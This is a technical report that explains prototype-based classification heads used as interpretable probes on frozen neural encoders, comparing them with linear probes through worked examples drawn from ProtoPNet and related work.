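# Prototype-based classification heads as interpretable probes on frozen neural representations

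## What is a prototype head on a frozen encoder, and why use one as a probe?

A prototype head is a small classifier attached to a large pretrained neural network. The network is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change while the head is trained. The head classifies an input by how closely parts of it resemble learned reference vectors, called prototypes. In many designs, each prototype stands for a piece of a real training example. To see why the system labeled a photograph "sparrow", a user can then look at the matching training photograph of a sparrow's head.

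Researchers attach such heads for two reasons. Some want a classifier whose decisions people can follow, in the form "this looks like that". Others want to study what the encoder has already learned to represent. Because the encoder is frozen, the head's performance is evidence about those representations. The two aims use mostly the same methods, and researchers often pursue both in one paper, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

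### From a photograph to vectors

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a type of network that first cuts an image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 × 224-pixel photograph of a clay-colored sparrow gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches of side 16, in 14 rows of 14. Each patch holds 768 color values (16 × 16 pixels, three colors each). A learned linear map turns those values into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" size. In each layer, self-attention updates each vector with information from all the others, and a small network then transforms each vector separately.

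The network outputs 196 vectors, still one for each patch, called patch tokens. The token for the patch over the sparrow's eye started as a description of 256 pixels and now describes that spot in the context of the whole picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put an extra vector, which belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence. Its final state is the summary token (often labeled CLS), and their classifier uses only this token. The network is called the encoder, and the vectors it produces are its representation of the photograph. Each layer produces different vectors, so we need to specify the layer when we make a claim about "the representation." Most studies use the last layer.

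In the Base size, each token has 768 numbers, so the 196 patch tokens have 150,528 in total, the same as the number of color values in the photograph. The encoder can lose information about the bird but cannot add any, though it can put the information into a form that a simple rule can use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the difference between the amount of information and its usability with a lion on the savannah, shown once as a picture and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code carries more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the picture.

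DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, is a recent encoder of this type. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes training it without labels, largely on 1.7 billion images selected from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The encoder uses 16-pixel patches, a summary token, and four "register" tokens, which correspond to no patch and are not used below. Its training included no species names, but a probe can test whether its tokens still distinguish a clay-colored sparrow from the closely related Brewer's sparrow.

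### Fine-tuning, freezing and probing

Suppose the task is to tell 200 bird species apart. The simplest classifier computes, for each species, a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the summary token, plus an offset. That takes 200 × 768 = 153,600 weights and 200 offsets, compared with 86 million weights in the encoder. Fine-tuning adjusts the classifier and the encoder together to reduce errors on the training photographs. If the encoder is frozen, the error signal isn't passed back into it, so training changes only the classifier.

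A probe is a small model trained on a frozen representation to find out what can be read from it. The one just described is a linear probe because it uses weighted sums. The same 153,600 weights can instead be part of a fine-tuned classifier if the encoder's 86 million weights are also trained. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used fine-tuning for their main results and a quick regression on the frozen representation for checks during development, when fine-tuning would have taken too much computation. Freezing also allows a single pass through one encoder to serve several tasks at once, which Siméoni and colleagues designed DINOv3 to do.

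A prototype head replaces the weighted sum over the summary token with comparisons to prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as a patch token. The head compares each prototype with all 196 patch tokens of the photograph, keeps the strength of the best match, and combines these strengths into a score for each species. If one prototype represents the striped crown of a clay-colored sparrow, a new photograph scores higher for that species when any of its patches has a similar token.

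In principle, there are two reasons to prefer this kind of head to a linear probe. The first is that it has access to each patch token, while a linear probe usually gets a single vector for the whole input. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) proposed "prototypical probing" for this reason in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*. Their method trains only the prototypes and the final weights. Their inputs were spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. A bird call fills only a small part of a spectrogram, so averaging over the whole image can obscure it.

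The other reason is that a linear probe returns an accuracy and a table of weights, while a prototype head also returns prototypes that people can inspect. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, built prototypes from the tokens of frozen encoders for images of the digestive tract. They wanted both an accurate classifier and a description of the interpretable structure already in the encoder. The benefit of inspecting prototypes depends on whether they show what the head actually responds to.

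### Two lines of work

The prototype head comes from research on interpretable classifiers. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued that when researchers explain a finished network after the fact, it can be easy to come up with several convincing but contradictory accounts of one decision, none of them the actual reason. They therefore built comparison with past cases into the network itself. For handwritten digits, their encoder compressed each image to 40 numbers, and the network learned 15 prototypes in that 40-dimensional space. The network classified a new digit by its distances to the prototypes, and a decoder turned each prototype back into a picture.

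Decoders of this kind did not produce realistic pictures for natural photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; published in 2019) removed the decoder and introduced ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), whose prototypes represent parts of an image, such as a head or a wing bar. During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, a step called projection. The prototype can then be shown as a picture of that patch. This design was based on how a radiologist compares a suspected tumor with typical tumor images. ProtoPNet shows which part of the image mattered, as a heat map does, and also what that part resembles.

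In this report, a prototype is any reference vector in the representation space that a head compares its inputs with, whether or not an image accompanies it. The word has other uses in machine learning, as Li and colleagues warned. In few-shot learning, where a system gets only a handful of examples per class, a prototype is usually the average of those examples and isn't expected to resemble a recognizable input.

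In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research that followed ProtoPNet. For the current version, they searched in January 2026 for papers published since 2019 that cite ProtoPNet, and found 1,395. Restricting these to 17 leading venues and to work that is mainly about prototype models like ProtoPNet left 53, of which 42 deal with images, two with text and one with sound. This filter is strict, so 53 understates the activity. The count rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. Part of the drop may be an artifact, since four of the five surveys in the collection date from 2023 and the database's venue information has errors, but Elhadri and colleagues also suggest that open problems may have slowed the field. They sort these problems into four groups: the number and quality of the prototypes, weak theory and unstandardized evaluation, a narrow range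 of tasks, and obstacles to safe practical use. They judge that the models are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after the fact.

Probing developed separately from prototype heads. Alain and Bengio placed a linear classifier at every layer of an image network and trained each one to predict the correct label from that layer alone. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without influencing what they measure, and they blocked any training signal from the probes to the network. A probe can also be trained on labels the network was not trained on, so in principle it can test whether any layer contains information about any chosen factor. Researchers in this line of work needed probes to be simple but did not need them to be interpretable.

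The two lines of work met recently. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of ten prototype models. Only four work without retraining the encoder, and all four date from 2024 or later. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) takes the prototype layer from interpretability research and uses it to evaluate six frozen audio encoders, with little emphasis on showing the prototypes to people. Learning prototypes separately from the features is an older practice. Before deep learning, "bag of visual words" systems computed image features by a fixed recipe and learned their typical patches in a separate step. Chen and colleagues presented joint training of the features and the prototypes as an advance over that approach, but joint training isn't possible when the encoder is frozen.

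### Three separate questions

Papers on prototype heads usually report accuracy, show some matched pairs of image patches, and draw a conclusion about the encoder. These involve different questions, and a good answer to one does not imply a good answer to the others.

Testing on held-out photographs is enough to show whether the head classifies well, but a good score does not show that the prototypes are informative. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) replaced real class prototypes with random or shuffled ones on frozen features, and the real ones did better by at most one percentage point in the combined classifier.

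A prototype head's explanations should match its computation and make sense to people, but a head can meet either requirement without the other. It might show a clear picture of a sparrow's crown when the match really came from the blurred grass behind it. Or it might show its matches accurately, but people might not recognize anything in them. Accuracy does not help with either requirement. For linear probes, *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the class scores for an image by the same amount. The predicted probabilities therefore stay the same, but the heat maps that standard methods derive from those weights can change completely. Better encoders do not automatically help either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study with human participants, found that a vision model's performance on tasks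 does not predict how understandable its features are.

*Does the head show what the encoder's representation contains?* This question is about the encoder's vectors, and the head is only a means of studying them. In an example from the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, a prototype network for skin lesions learned several prototypes, one of which represented colored patches that appeared only in the pictures of benign lesions. If a head on a frozen encoder learned that prototype, it might score well on this dataset, and its explanation would be truthful and easy to read. Even so, the prototype would show only that the representation contains information about the colored patches, not whether it also contains information about the lesion.

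### Why the encoder has to stay fixed

ProtoPNet cannot be used to answer the question about the representation, because its training changes the encoder. Chen and colleagues started from an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs and then trained it together with the prototypes. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, their training objective has a term that pulls at least one patch of every training image toward a prototype of its own class, and another that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Both terms act on the encoder as well as on the prototypes, so sparrow heads lie close to a sparrow-head prototype because the training moved them there. Chen and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a space in which distances are meaningful. Li and colleagues likewise credited their network's high performance to its space being able to adapt.

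Suppose the pretrained encoder gives the clay-colored sparrow and the Brewer's sparrow nearly the same tokens. Joint training will correct mistakes between the two by adjusting the encoder's weights until the tokens differ, and the finished model will have a good prototype for each species. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell that the original encoder hardly distinguished them. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis object more generally that, with joint optimization, the quality of the prototypes and the adaptation of the encoder "cannot be disentangled". For the same reason, they declined to compare their accuracy with that of jointly trained networks.

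When the encoder is frozen, training can change the prototypes but not the tokens. If two photographs produce identical tokens, every head gives them identical scores, so a head that reliably separates two species must be using a difference already present in the tokens. Freezing also makes encoders easier to compare. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis applied one procedure to two encoders of the same design, one pretrained on everyday photographs and the other on endoscopy images. Since neither encoder could adapt to the task, a difference in the results suggests an effect of the pretraining.

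A prototype head's failure is weaker evidence about what the frozen encoder represents than its success. When the head fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that similarity to a few prototypes cannot detect. Success is also limited evidence, because the head learns from labels and so contributes to the accuracy.

How much was frozen also matters. Many designs put an adapter (a few trainable layers) between the encoder and the prototypes, and the more flexible the adapter is, the more it can reshape the space, as joint training would. The label "frozen" can also be inaccurate. Janusz and colleagues list a modified version of PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network, among their frozen-encoder results, although they had unfrozen the last stage of its encoder so that the prototypes could adapt.

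## How does a prototype head turn an input into a class score?

Prototype heads compare an input with prototypes, find the best matches, and compute class scores from them. This order hardly changes from one head to another, though heads differ in how they measure similarity, train the prototypes and weigh the matches. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) argues that every existing extension of ProtoPNet fits one scheme: an encoder, a layer of prototypes, and a final part that turns similarities into class scores.

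### From patch tokens to class scores

ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. Chen and colleagues added two small trainable layers on top of it. For a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, these layers output a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The prototype head then processes these 49 vectors the same way it processes a vision transformer's 196 patch tokens.

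ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and compares each prototype with 49 patches of a photograph, which makes 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 comparisons. The 49 similarities to a single prototype form a coarse map of the image, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph to produce the heat map shown to users. The head then keeps only the largest of the 49 values, a step called max pooling. The score therefore doesn't depend on where the matching part is, and a second matching patch doesn't increase it. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the highest similarity was 3.954 for a prototype showing the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 for one showing the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

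The final layer has one weight for each pair of a prototype and a class. For each class, it multiplies the image's similarity to every prototype by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. A softmax function then turns the 200 sums into probabilities. Chen and colleagues print part of this sum for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched one prototype and contributed 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 points. The wing contributed 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, and a third match contributed 4.310. The species received 32.736 points in total, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The three matches shown account for 16.929 points, about half of the red-bellied woodpecker's total. The figure leaves out the matches that contributed the rest, so a short list of matched pairs can be correct and still omit much of the reason for a decision.

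### Distance or angle

ProtoPNet measures similarity by distance. For a patch token z and a prototype p,

similarity(z, p) = log [ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, and ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. At large distances the fraction is close to 1, so the similarity is close to 0, but it is never negative. The similarity reaches its maximum, log(1/ε), when the token coincides with the prototype. This maximum is about 9.2 if ε is 0.0001.

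This formula gives high similarity scores mainly to tokens very close to the prototype. Halving the distance from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the similarity from 1.6 to 2.8, while halving it from 8 to 4 raises it only from 0.02 to 0.06. The two sparrow scores, 3.954 and 1.447, correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 respectively.

Many later heads use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors:

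cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because it depends only on direction, making a token's vector longer doesn't change its score. For example, the token (3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the prototype (1, 0), but the squared distance between them is 4 and their log-distance similarity is only 0.22.

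If both vectors have length 1, then ‖z − p‖² = 2 − 2 cos(z, p), so distance and cosine rank all patches in the same order. The logarithm keeps that order but stretches the differences near a perfect match. Moffett, Willard and colleagues found in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that cosine gave better accuracy than distance in five prototype architectures. Scaling the vectors before measuring distance can test how much of this advantage comes from ignoring length. The supplement, *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need* (2026), adds a version that scales both vectors to length 1 before applying the log formula. On CUB-200-2011, the bird photographs that Chen and colleagues also used, ProtoPNet with the encoder DenseNet-161 scored 69.2% with plain distance, 77.8% with scaled vectors and 78.6% with cosine. With the older encoder VGG-19,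 scaling lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 67.3%, while cosine raised it to 73.4%. Ignoring length therefore explains most of the gain with DenseNet-161 but none of it with VGG-19. The encoders in these experiments were trained together with the heads and could adapt to each measure. A frozen encoder can't, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, say that distance is a weak measure because, in a space with enough dimensions, all points are far apart and distance loses its meaning. They also describe Gaussian prototypes, which have a learned width as well as a position. The wider the prototype, the farther away a token can be and still produce a strong response. A user would need to know both the width and the exemplar to understand what counts as a match.

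### A small example by hand

An example image has three patches, whose tokens are (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Class A has the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class B has (−1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8). All of these vectors have length 1, so the cosine between any two is their dot product. For the first patch and A's first prototype, the cosine is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

| Prototype | Patch (0.8, 0.6) | Patch (0, 1) | Patch (−0.6, 0.8) | Maximum |
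|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| A: (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B: (−1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | 0 |

In this example, each prototype counts only toward its own class, with a weight of 1, and each class has an offset (or bias) of −2. Rauch and colleagues start training their bird-sound head from these values. The scores are 0.8 + 1 − 2 = −0.2 for A and 0.6 + 0 − 2 = −1.4 for B. Several birds can sing in one recording, so their head uses a sigmoid function to turn each score into a separate probability, and the probabilities don't have to sum to 1. A gets 45% and B gets 20%. They chose a negative offset so that a class whose similarities are all zero gets a low probability, which is 12% here.

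The explanation for A would show the first patch next to A's first prototype and the second patch next to A's second. The exact match contributes 1 of the 1.8 points of similarity, or 56%. With the log-distance formula and ε = 0.0001, the two matches score 1.25 and 9.21, so the exact match contributes 88%. The head predicts class A either way, but the choice of similarity measure changes each match's share of the total.

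If the head averages the three patches before comparing them, the average is (0.07, 0.8), and its similarity to A's first prototype falls from 0.80 to 0.08. The first patch points to the right and the third to the left, so they nearly cancel, and most of the evidence for that prototype is lost. Class A still has the higher score, −0.92 against −2.83, because the average points in almost the same direction as A's second prototype. The loss gets worse with more patches. If one token out of 196 is (1, 0) and the others are all (0, 1), averaging cuts the best similarity to (1, 0) from 1 to about 0.005. Averaging dilutes a short bird call in a long spectrogram in much the same way. Max pooling has the opposite weakness, because one accidental match anywhere in the background counts in full.

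### ProtoPNet's three training stages

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues train the encoder and the prototypes together and hold the final weights fixed. Training minimizes the classification error plus λ₁ × Clst plus λ₂ × Sep, where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count. Over n training images,

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over patches z of image i and prototypes p of its own class

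Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over patches z of image i and prototypes p of all other classes

The clustering loss, Clst, is the pulling term mentioned earlier, and the separation loss, Sep, is the pushing term. Clst counts only the smallest distance in each image, so most patches and prototypes can be far from each other. Sep has a minus sign, so it falls as the closest prototype of another class gets farther away. This discourages prototypes for features that many classes share. If many species have black legs, a prototype for black legs would be close to patches from many classes, and Sep would be high.

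The fixed final weights have a similar effect. In this stage, a prototype's weight is 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so an input's resemblance to another class's prototype lowers the score of the correct class and raises the classification error.

Neither loss contains any information about body parts. If a patch showing a sparrow's wing is close to a prototype for its crown, Clst is just as low as if the patch showed a crown. *PIP-Net* (2023) proposes that this is the main reason patches with similar representations often don't look similar to people, since the earlier models encourage interpretability only at the class level. When the encoder is frozen, the two losses have even less influence because they act only on the prototypes.

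The second stage is projection. The third adjusts only the final weights, minimizing the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that connect prototypes to other classes. The penalty pushes these weights from −0.5 toward 0. It does not apply to the weights that connect prototypes to their own class, so the woodpecker's weights could grow from 1 to between 1.1 and 1.2. This minimization problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

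Training usually repeats these stages. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need* adds an initial warm-up phase that trains only the prototypes and the added layers. With a frozen encoder, all of training works this way, apart from projection and the adjustment of the final weights. Willard and colleagues found that projection can reduce accuracy early in training and that this effect settles down later, so a rule that stops training as soon as accuracy levels off would be misleading. They stop only after three projections in a row with no improvement in accuracy, measured either just before or just after projection.

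### Why projection justifies showing an exemplar

Before projection, a prototype is a vector adjusted to reduce the training error. Even the nearest training patch's token may be some distance from it, in which case a picture of that patch would only approximately illustrate the prototype. After projection, the prototype is identical to the patch's token, so the head computes the input's similarity to that patch as the encoder represents it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, describe this identity as the condition for visualizing a prototype, but add that the picture doesn't show whether color, shape or texture produced the match.

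To turn the token into a picture, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the trained network, enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph, and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains all pixels at or above the map's 95th percentile. The rectangle therefore covers at least 5% of the photograph, compared with about 2% for one cell of the 7 × 7 grid.

A head that only has to classify can skip projection, and moving the prototypes after training could spoil the predictions. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when it doesn't. Take an image that the model classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let z be the image's nearest patch token, and let δ be some number between 0 and 1. The theorem has these conditions:

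- After projection, z is still the image's nearest token to that prototype.
- Each prototype of the correct class was within √(1 − δ) of z, and projection moves it by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from z.
- Projection moves each prototype of the other classes by at most θ times its distance from z, minus √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).
- All classes have the same number of prototypes, m′. The final weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class, and 0 otherwise.

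Under these conditions, the correct class's score falls by at most Δ = m′ log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)], and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. If the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ, the prediction stays the same.

With δ = 0.21, projection may move each prototype by up to about a tenth of its distance from the image's nearest token. With ten prototypes per class, the guarantee then applies only if the correct class leads by at least about 15.5 points. The red-bellied woodpecker in the earlier example led the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85 points, so even a decision that clear would only just qualify. No choice of δ brings the required lead below 13.8. The bound is also loose, because Δ stays near 6.9 even as δ approaches 0 and the permitted movement shrinks to nothing.

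The last condition does not hold for ProtoPNet as Chen and colleagues train it, because the weights to other classes are still −0.5 at the first projection. The theorem is better evidence for their informal reading, that small prototype movements do not change confident correct predictions, than for the safety of any particular projection. Chen and colleagues rely on the clustering loss to keep the movements small. With a frozen encoder, whether they stay small depends on whether useful prototypes exist close to the tokens the encoder already produces.

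Projection can also reduce the number of distinct prototypes, because several may have the same nearest patch. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need* measured this in the most accurate tenth of its models. For ProtoPNet on the uncropped bird photographs, 29% to 39% of the prototypes remained distinct with cosine similarity, and 63% to 82% with distance. At the cosine rate, a species that starts with ten prototypes ends with three or four, so a user may have far fewer exemplars to look at than the number set before training.

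*This Looks Like Those* (2023) illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one. It gives each prototype a radius and caps the similarity, so that every patch inside the resulting ball gets the same top score and is an equally valid exemplar. If the patches shown are all crowns in different colors, for example, the user can infer that color matters little.

### How the weights and prototypes change the explanation

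Elhadri and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's final weights must be positive, but Chen and colleagues impose no such constraint. Their penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes toward zero but allows negative values, and it does not apply to the weights between prototypes and their own class. The original network also has no offset. The non-negative weights and the offset of −2 in the worked example come from the later head by Rauch and colleagues.

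The choice of weights affects the explanation a user sees. If the small example had weights of −0.5 between classes, then, leaving out the offset, A would score 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 and B would score 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.8 = −0.3. The explanation of B's score would mainly be that the image resembles A. Chen and colleagues wanted their model to rely less on this kind of negative reasoning, in which a bird belongs to one species because it lacks the marks of another. If the weights are non-negative and each prototype serves one class, the explanation of a class's score contains only that class's prototypes, and a better match can never lower the score. However, such a head cannot directly count a feature against a class. For example, if two species differ only in that one has a wing bar, a photograph of the barred species can match every prototype of the plain one. The head will then classify the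 photograph correctly only if the wing bar adds enough to the barred species' score.

Whether classes share prototypes also affects what a user can learn. Of the 14 models that Li, Rudolf and colleagues list, ten assign each prototype to a single class. The user then always sees an exemplar from the class in question, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that this produces redundant prototypes, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. In the small example, the prototype (0, 1) belongs only to class A, so its feature appears as evidence for A alone. If class B shared this prototype, B's score would rise from −1.4 to −0.4 and A's would stay at −0.2. The user could then see that both classes have the feature and that the decision depends on the remaining match, 0.8 for A against 0.6 for B.

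*ProtoPShare* (2020) merges similar prototypes after training to reduce their number, and the merged prototypes show which classes resemble each other. Similarity is measured by how prototypes behave on data, because two that look alike to people, such as two car fenders, can be far apart in the representation. ProtoTree also shares prototypes between classes, but arranges them in a decision tree. In the experiments in *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need*, ProtoTree used 199 prototypes for 200 bird species and reached 82.5% accuracy with cosine similarity and a ResNet-50 encoder. ProtoPNet used 829 prototypes and reached 86.5%. Prototype sharing, the tree structure, or both may explain some of this difference in accuracy.

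Diversity losses discourage repeated prototypes within a class. In the small example, if both of A's prototypes were (0, 1), A's score would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, higher than the −0.2 it gets from two different prototypes. Training can therefore favor duplicates, and the user would see one match counted twice. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) builds on an earlier model, TesNet, whose training encourages the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Rauch and colleagues adapted such a loss for their head.

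Two orthogonal prototypes can still look alike to people, since both may have a sparrow's head as their exemplar. They may also stop being distinct after projection. In *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need*, TesNet with cosine similarity kept 52% and 60% of its prototypes distinct on the bird photographs with two encoders, about twice ProtoPNet's share. With VGG-19 it kept 35%, slightly less than ProtoPNet's 39%. If a frozen encoder's tokens all point in roughly similar directions, orthogonal prototypes can't all be close to real tokens, so projection has to move some of them a long way or leave them less diverse than the loss made them.

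## How does a prototype head differ from a linear probe?

The simplest prototype head is a linear probe written in another form. It takes one vector z per input from the encoder, such as the summary token, and has one prototype cₖ for each class k. It scores each class by the negative squared distance between z and the class's prototype, −‖z − cₖ‖², and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses this rule, with the average of a class's few examples as its prototype, and shows that the rule is a linear classifier.

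### One prototype per class

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

−‖z − cₖ‖² = −‖z‖² + 2cₖ · z − ‖cₖ‖²

The term −‖z‖² is the same for every class, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The rest of the score is a weighted sum of z's coordinates, with weights 2cₖ and offset −‖cₖ‖².

For example, let the prototypes be c₁ = (2, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), and let z = (1, 1). The squared distances from z to the prototypes are 2 and 1, so the scores are −2 and −1, a difference of −1. In the linear form, class 1 has weights (4, 0) and offset −4, which gives 4 − 4 = 0. Class 2 has weights (0, 2) and offset −1, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. The difference is again −1, and both forms give class 1 a probability of 27%.

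Such a head therefore can't extract anything from the representation that a linear probe couldn't. This remains largely true with cosine similarity, because dividing by ‖z‖ rescales all class scores by the same factor, so the predicted class is still the one with the largest weighted sum.

*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that the prototype head's rule is linear in the encoder's output, not in the raw input. Snell and colleagues suggested that their method works well despite this linearity because the encoder can learn all the nonlinearity the task needs. But they trained their encoder for this purpose, whereas a frozen encoder can't adapt, so the classes may not be linearly separable in its output.

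A linear probe can also usually be rewritten as a prototype head. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* that a linear classifier with weights Wₖ and offsets bₖ is a nearest-prototype rule with prototypes Wₖ/2 if bₖ = −¼‖Wₖ‖². Other offsets favor some classes, because the classifier then compares squared distances minus a constant for each class. But, as noted earlier, adding one vector v to every class's weights doesn't affect the probabilities, and a suitable v usually removes this advantage. For 200 bird species and 768 coordinates, finding v means solving 199 linear equations in 768 unknowns. If the differences between one species' weight vector and each of the others are linearly independent, a solution exists, and the linear probe is exactly equivalent to a prototype head with one prototype per species.

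Many different pairs of prototypes give the same classifier. Adding (1, 2) to both prototypes in the example moves them to (3, 2) and (1, 3). The squared distances from z become 5 and 4, so the difference between the scores is still −1. The difference is also unchanged for every other input, so the two heads always agree. Yet the training examples nearest to their prototypes may be different, so users could see different exemplars for the same classifier. Heat maps have the same problem. Gairola and colleagues put images of several classes into one grid and measured how much of a heat map's positive evidence fell on the image of the right class. Two linear probes with identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

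The simple prototype head differs from a linear probe in its constraints. Its class means are not adjusted to reduce classification error, and projection allows only vectors that come from real training inputs. Such constraints can greatly increase the number of prototypes needed. Anthony (2026), in *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions*, considers inputs that are strings of zeros and ones. Two freely placed prototypes are enough for any linear rule on these inputs that assigns both labels. If the prototypes must also be strings of zeros and ones, some linear rules need a number of prototypes that grows exponentially with the length of the string. This is a worst case and doesn't describe a typical encoder, but it shows that requiring real examples as prototypes can have a much larger effect than a small loss of precision.

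### Several prototypes per class

A linear probe cannot separate class A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It assigns a point z to A if w · z + b is positive and to B if it is negative. The coordinates of the two A points cancel when added, so their values of w · z + b sum to 2b, and the same is true of the B points. If the probe classified all four points correctly, 2b would have to be both positive and negative. It can classify three of them correctly. For example, x + y − 1 is positive only at (1, 1), so it gets only (−1, −1) wrong.

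Classifying by the nearest class mean does even worse here, because both means are (0, 0). *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) describes this weakness and recommends finding several centers per class by clustering. A head that gives each input the label of its nearest prototype classifies all four points correctly if each class has two prototypes, one on each of its points. *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023) uses this winner-takes-all rule on frozen encoders.

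However, adding prototypes doesn't help every head. Many heads sum the similarities to all of a class's prototypes instead of using only the nearest one. The table shows the scores at (1, 1), which belongs to A, for four ways of combining the same four prototypes. The log-distance row uses ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001. By symmetry, the other three points give the same results.

| Score of a class | A | B | Result |
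|---|---|---|---|
| Negative squared distance to its nearest prototype | 0 | −4 | Correct |
| Sum of log-distance similarities | 9.33 | 0.45 | Correct |
| Sum of negative squared distances | −8 | −8 | Tie |
| Sum of cosines | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The log-distance formula works because it scores near-perfect matches much higher than other matches, which cosines don't do. A weighted sum of cosines between prototypes and one vector z equals a single weighted sum of z's coordinates, divided by ‖z‖. Twenty prototypes per class therefore merge into one weight vector per class, and the head is no more flexible than a linear probe on vectors scaled to length 1. The bird-sound head by Rauch and colleagues adds up cosines this way, so its extra flexibility must come from another part of the design.

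### The maximum over positions

A prototype head uses max pooling, which lets it distinguish some images that a linear probe on averaged patch tokens cannot. Suppose one image has the patch tokens (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another has (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so the linear probe gives them identical scores. A head with the prototype (1, 0) scores each image by its best-matching patch, which gives 1 for the first image and 0 for the second.

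The linear probe is at a disadvantage in this example because of its input, but a linear probe can also take all the tokens as input. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* includes a probe that does this by joining the tokens into one long vector. For the large bird-sound encoder of Rauch and colleagues, a five-second spectrogram gives 8 × 32 = 256 tokens of 1,024 numbers each. Joining them would require 262,144 weights per species, or 5.5 million for 21 species. The probe would also have to learn the same call separately at every position, whereas max pooling applies each prototype at all positions.

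Max pooling doesn't require prototypes. A linear classifier can score every patch token and keep the highest score for each class. With one prototype per class and cosine similarity, a prototype head does almost exactly this. If a prototype head outperforms a linear probe applied to the averaged patch tokens or a summary token, then access to individual patch tokens, the extra parameters, or both helped. To show that the prototypes themselves helped, researchers would need to compare the head with a linear classifier that uses the same pooling.

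### Similarity scales and adapters

A learned similarity scale breaks the equivalence with a linear probe only if it differs between prototypes. Multiplying every squared distance by one shared number β multiplies all weights and offsets by β, and the head stays linear. If each prototype has its own β, the ‖z‖² terms no longer cancel and the boundary becomes curved. For example, let A's prototype be (0, 0) with β = 4 and B's be (3, 0) with β = 1. The head predicts class A only inside a circle of radius 2 around (−1, 0). Gaussian prototypes with individual widths can produce such boundaries.

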